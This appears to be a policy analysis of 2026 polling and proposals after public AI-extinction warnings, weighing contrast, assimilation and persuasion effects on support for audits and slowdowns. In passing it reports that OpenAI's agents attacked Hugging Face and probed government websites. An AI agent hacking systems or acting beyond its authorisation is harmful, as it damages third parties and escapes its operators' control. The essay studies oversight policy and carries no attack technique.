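Being insiders made the two men harder to dismiss as cranks. Coxon could also show that he wasn't promoting Anthropic's shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to win would eventually make companies cut corners, so he mainly revealed how frightened his colleagues were.

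On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right".

Politicians took opposing positions. Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence and planned a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". At the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, he and Bannon demanded tighter limits on AI. Trump rejected a slowdown and posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". On 19 September, he said he would create an AI force.

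Ten days later, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord under which the companies would "self-police". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### What each explanation predicts

If the warnings affected support for moderate proposals, the polls should show different patterns depending on how they did it.

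| Explanation | Worry about AI | Support for regulation | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Little change | Up | Little change |
| Assimilation | Little change | Down | Down |
| Persuasion | Up | Up | Up |

Contrast should mostly affect people who reject the warnings. Persuasion is the hardest to identify because a frightening cyberattack would raise all three numbers just as persuasion would.

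### Polls before and after

Pollsters rarely asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September, so the comparisons mostly combine different surveys:

- **Pace.** In May, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether AI development was moving too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar question from the AP-NORC Center, published on 8 October.
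- **Regulation.** In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI". In October, the University of Georgia asked 1,000 likely voters in the state whether the government should do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The results are in Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).
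- **A pause.** In April 2023, YouGov asked about pausing certain kinds of AI research, a poll that Rethink Priorities (2023) later tried to replicate. Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico made people choose. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the options as pausing because AI is already advanced enough, or continuing because of the benefits.
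- **Extinction.** YouGov asked in 2023 and again in September 2026 whether people were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, October 2026) |
| Government should do more to regulate AI | 74% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | Nearly 70% (Georgia voters, October 2026) |
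| Pause development | 58% to 61% (YouGov, April 2023) | 48% (Public First, September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (YouGov, 2023) | 61% (YouGov, September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (YouGov, 2023) | 44% (YouGov, September 2026) |

Only worry among liberals clearly rose, and that comparison covers more than three years, during which concern did not rise steadily. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about "the end of the human race on Earth". The figure was 36% in a smaller survey in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Some of the later rise may have happened before Coxon resigned.

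The apparent falls are no more reliable. Georgia is only one state, and the questions about a pause differed. Respondents in 2023 could support or oppose a pause, while those in 2026 were asked to choose between pausing and continuing, and 22% of them said they didn't know.

These polls would probably miss a flank effect even if one existed. Simpson and colleagues found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for moderates. On a yes-or-no question that 74% of people answer one way, the standard deviation is √(0.74 × 0.26), or about 0.44, so the same effect would move the result by only 6 percentage points.

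Changing the question can easily make a bigger difference than that. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) found in April that 57% of 2,840 voters wanted "significant" regulation. A month later, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77% of 1,002 voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Those results are 20 points apart, and both came before the July attack and Coxon's post.

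Support also started high, which left it less room to grow, as with the nuclear freeze in 1983. After the warnings, 74% of voters favoured a new bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026). That is strong support for a moderate proposal, but without an earlier poll on the same question, it doesn't show a change.

A better test would repeat a specific question word for word. In June, the polling and policy group AIPI (2026) asked about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release. If it asked a similar sample the same question again, the change in answers would be more informative than any row of the table, though it would also reflect everything else that happened after June.

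### Did Republicans turn away?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to have grown. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a difference of 9 points. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so, a difference of about 25 points.

Other autumn polls also found a wide gap between Democrats and Republicans. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

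Republicans who associated the warnings with the left might have reacted this way, which would be assimilation. But Trump had told them the fears were a hoax, and many voters follow their party's leader. He would probably have opposed a slowdown even if nobody had mentioned extinction, because he had rejected AI regulation since taking office. The Politico poll also complicates this explanation, because 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

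Republicans' doubts about the danger did not turn most of them against regulation. In the Georgia poll, 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more, compared with 82% of Democrats. This fits a contrast effect, in which people who don't share the alarm still support the milder response. But 51% of Republicans in Verasight's April poll already wanted significant regulation, so many of them supported it before Coxon could have made it look reasonable by comparison.

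The warnings had a clearer effect on public attention. In a poll of 3,008 voters that ended in early June, The Argument found that about a quarter thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that after Coxon's post, the research firm Blue Rose found that the importance of AI to the public had grown more in a week than in the past year. Politicians who already knew that voters favoured regulation may have given that preference little weight because so few voters cared much about it. More public attention could therefore help moderate proposals without changing anyone's opinion of them.

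### Other causes

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the most serious rival explanation. In the October ABC poll, people were most worried about hacking, which AI had recently done. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

The effects of the attack and the warnings are also hard to separate. Coxon cited the attack as a "warning shot", so the millions of people who heard his warning probably heard about the attack too. The attack also made his warning more believable. Later incidents added to the effects of both. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

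Many Americans also disliked AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In results published before Coxon's post, Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Georgia, 61% of likely voters opposed more data centres, mostly because of their effects on the environment and nearby residents. A voter angry about electricity bills may tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI, whatever their view of p(doom).

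Support for regulation was already rising before the September warnings. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 76% by September.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gave people another reason to be suspicious. Axios notes that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. If the warnings made those people distrust Anthropic's proposals, they may have been reacting to the company's motives rather than the size of the estimate. Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to *Politico*, Kommersant's Russian report on the poll.

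### Which proposals gained?

Embedded evaluators gained the most. Under Amodei's plan, each leading AI company would give an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's reason, which is that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

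This is a stronger version of the audits that Wiener left out of SB 53. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Within days of the warnings, the heads of two leading AI companies had endorsed a demanding form of audit, while California and New York had not required even yearly audits.

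The warnings may have made these promises easier to make, but Amodei gave other reasons. He wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months" because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer. Johnston reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed slowing down. Amodei might therefore have published much the same plan if Coxon had stayed in his job, though perhaps not that week or to such a large audience.

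External auditors also appear in the White House accord. This helps moderates only if the companies keep their word, and a voluntary promise can make a binding law seem unnecessary. The accord also depends on companies regulating themselves, an arrangement that most Georgia voters rejected a week or two later.

In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed a more careful approach to the most powerful models. She told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with leading AI laboratories and work with other countries to evaluate models and give early warning of dangers. According to Irtafax's account of the Politico poll, between 45% and 51% of people in each of the six countries surveyed favoured a pause, which suggests she had public support for this approach.

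The parts of Amodei's plan that need governments fared worse. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they could break American antitrust law, which forbids collusion between competitors. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown. The final step, an agreement that includes authoritarian countries, would be even harder.

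The warnings did not necessarily cause the laws that followed them. California's SB 813 had already passed the legislature when Coxon resigned, and so had the earlier state laws on transparency. Johnston reports that many lawmakers began calling for regulation after Coxon's post, but calling for regulation is much easier than passing it.

### Slowing down becomes the moderate position

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause was among the more radical demands in the debate. Amodei still opposed a substantial slowdown in January 2026, but by September he was calling for one, and journalists were presenting his proposal as the middle position. Outlook India described his argument as "narrower" than a moratorium, and The Indian Express emphasised that he was not asking for an outright halt.

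Amodei still considers the 2023 pause letter premature. As Ball summarises his argument, models at the time couldn't act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, so studying how to control them was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers have models worth studying. If he is right, the policy became more reasonable because AI changed.

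Contrast with stricter proposals may also have contributed. Sanders's permanent ban and the "temporary ban on improving model capabilities" that Coxon floated both went further than Amodei's plan, which became the compromise between them and doing nothing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) shows the appeal of that position. In its YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but many wanted it to slow down. Most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, which a ban would make difficult.

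The CBS result also suggests that not all of the 48% who chose a pause in the Politico poll want a halt. Some probably meant that AI companies should take more time, so the same person could have chosen a pause in one survey and a slowdown in the other without changing their mind.

### The campaign against safety advocates

As more people called for a slowdown, others began attacking the people who had warned about AI. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts that promoted these attacks, and sorted their posts into nine types. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and claiming that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Posts of each type increased sharply after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

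Johnston traces much of this activity to accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. They include Leading the Future and one of its backers, Andreessen Horowitz. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston's data are better evidence of who was loud than of a coordinated campaign. He searched for accounts that made these attacks, so he can't say what share of the whole discussion they represent. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by 25 September, so nearly every argument about AI safety, friendly or hostile, probably became more common. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI too.

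The choice of targets matters more for moderate proposals. One of the nine lines of attack targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. Organisations like METR could supply embedded evaluators. Critics who discredit it as part of a doomer cult make audits harder to defend, whatever its staff think about extinction.

A Dossier article treats Coxon's warning, Amodei's plan and the evaluators as parts of one "doomer" project, and calls the evaluators "likeminded members of the San Francisco AI safety gang". The Indian Express and Outlook India had presented Amodei's plan as milder than a halt, but the Dossier article called it "unilateral disarmament". Whether the plan benefited from contrast with more extreme positions or suffered from being grouped with them depended on which account people read.

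Some of the article's objections do not depend on that association. The writer argues that small companies could not afford to comply with Amodei's rules and that the leading companies would end up with a cartel. Vance similarly wondered, as he had in Paris, whether the largest companies were calling for regulation as a "Trojan horse" to protect themselves. A company that asked for audits without mentioning extinction would face the same objections.

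Dossier claims that the warnings "backfired" by producing organised opposition. Johnston's data partly support this, since the attacks increased straight afterwards. But Leading the Future had started a year earlier, so the warnings gave existing opponents a new reason to speak up. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chip sales would fall in a slowdown, called the fears "made up".

Johnston thinks the campaign is working "in many ways", and points to the White House. The polls give this view less support. Most Republicans in the Georgia survey, which came about a month after the attacks began, still wanted more regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

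### The elections and after

The elections of 3 November were a poor test of the warnings' effect, because a candidate who supported audits could win or lose for many reasons unrelated to Coxon. Data centres were prominent in major races, and few Americans thought either party would handle AI better. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 45% of voters named inflation as their top personal concern.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a day after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared. The same month, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he set out principles for AI legislation and steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

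Amodei also recalled that people used to treat p(doom) as a fixed probability, as if building AI meant rolling "grim cosmic dice". He said he had always thought this was wrong because the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments do. His 2025 estimate of 25% is compatible with this view if it reflected what he expected people to do. The view also makes the argument for audits clearer than a percentage alone does, because listeners learn that the probability could fall.

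In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum for effective legislation and opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules. But Mowshowitz thinks even the best practices Anthropic is promoting are "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. So some critics consider embedded evaluators a doomer plot, while others consider them far too little. This makes embedded evaluators look moderate, but they still need support from people who can pass a law.
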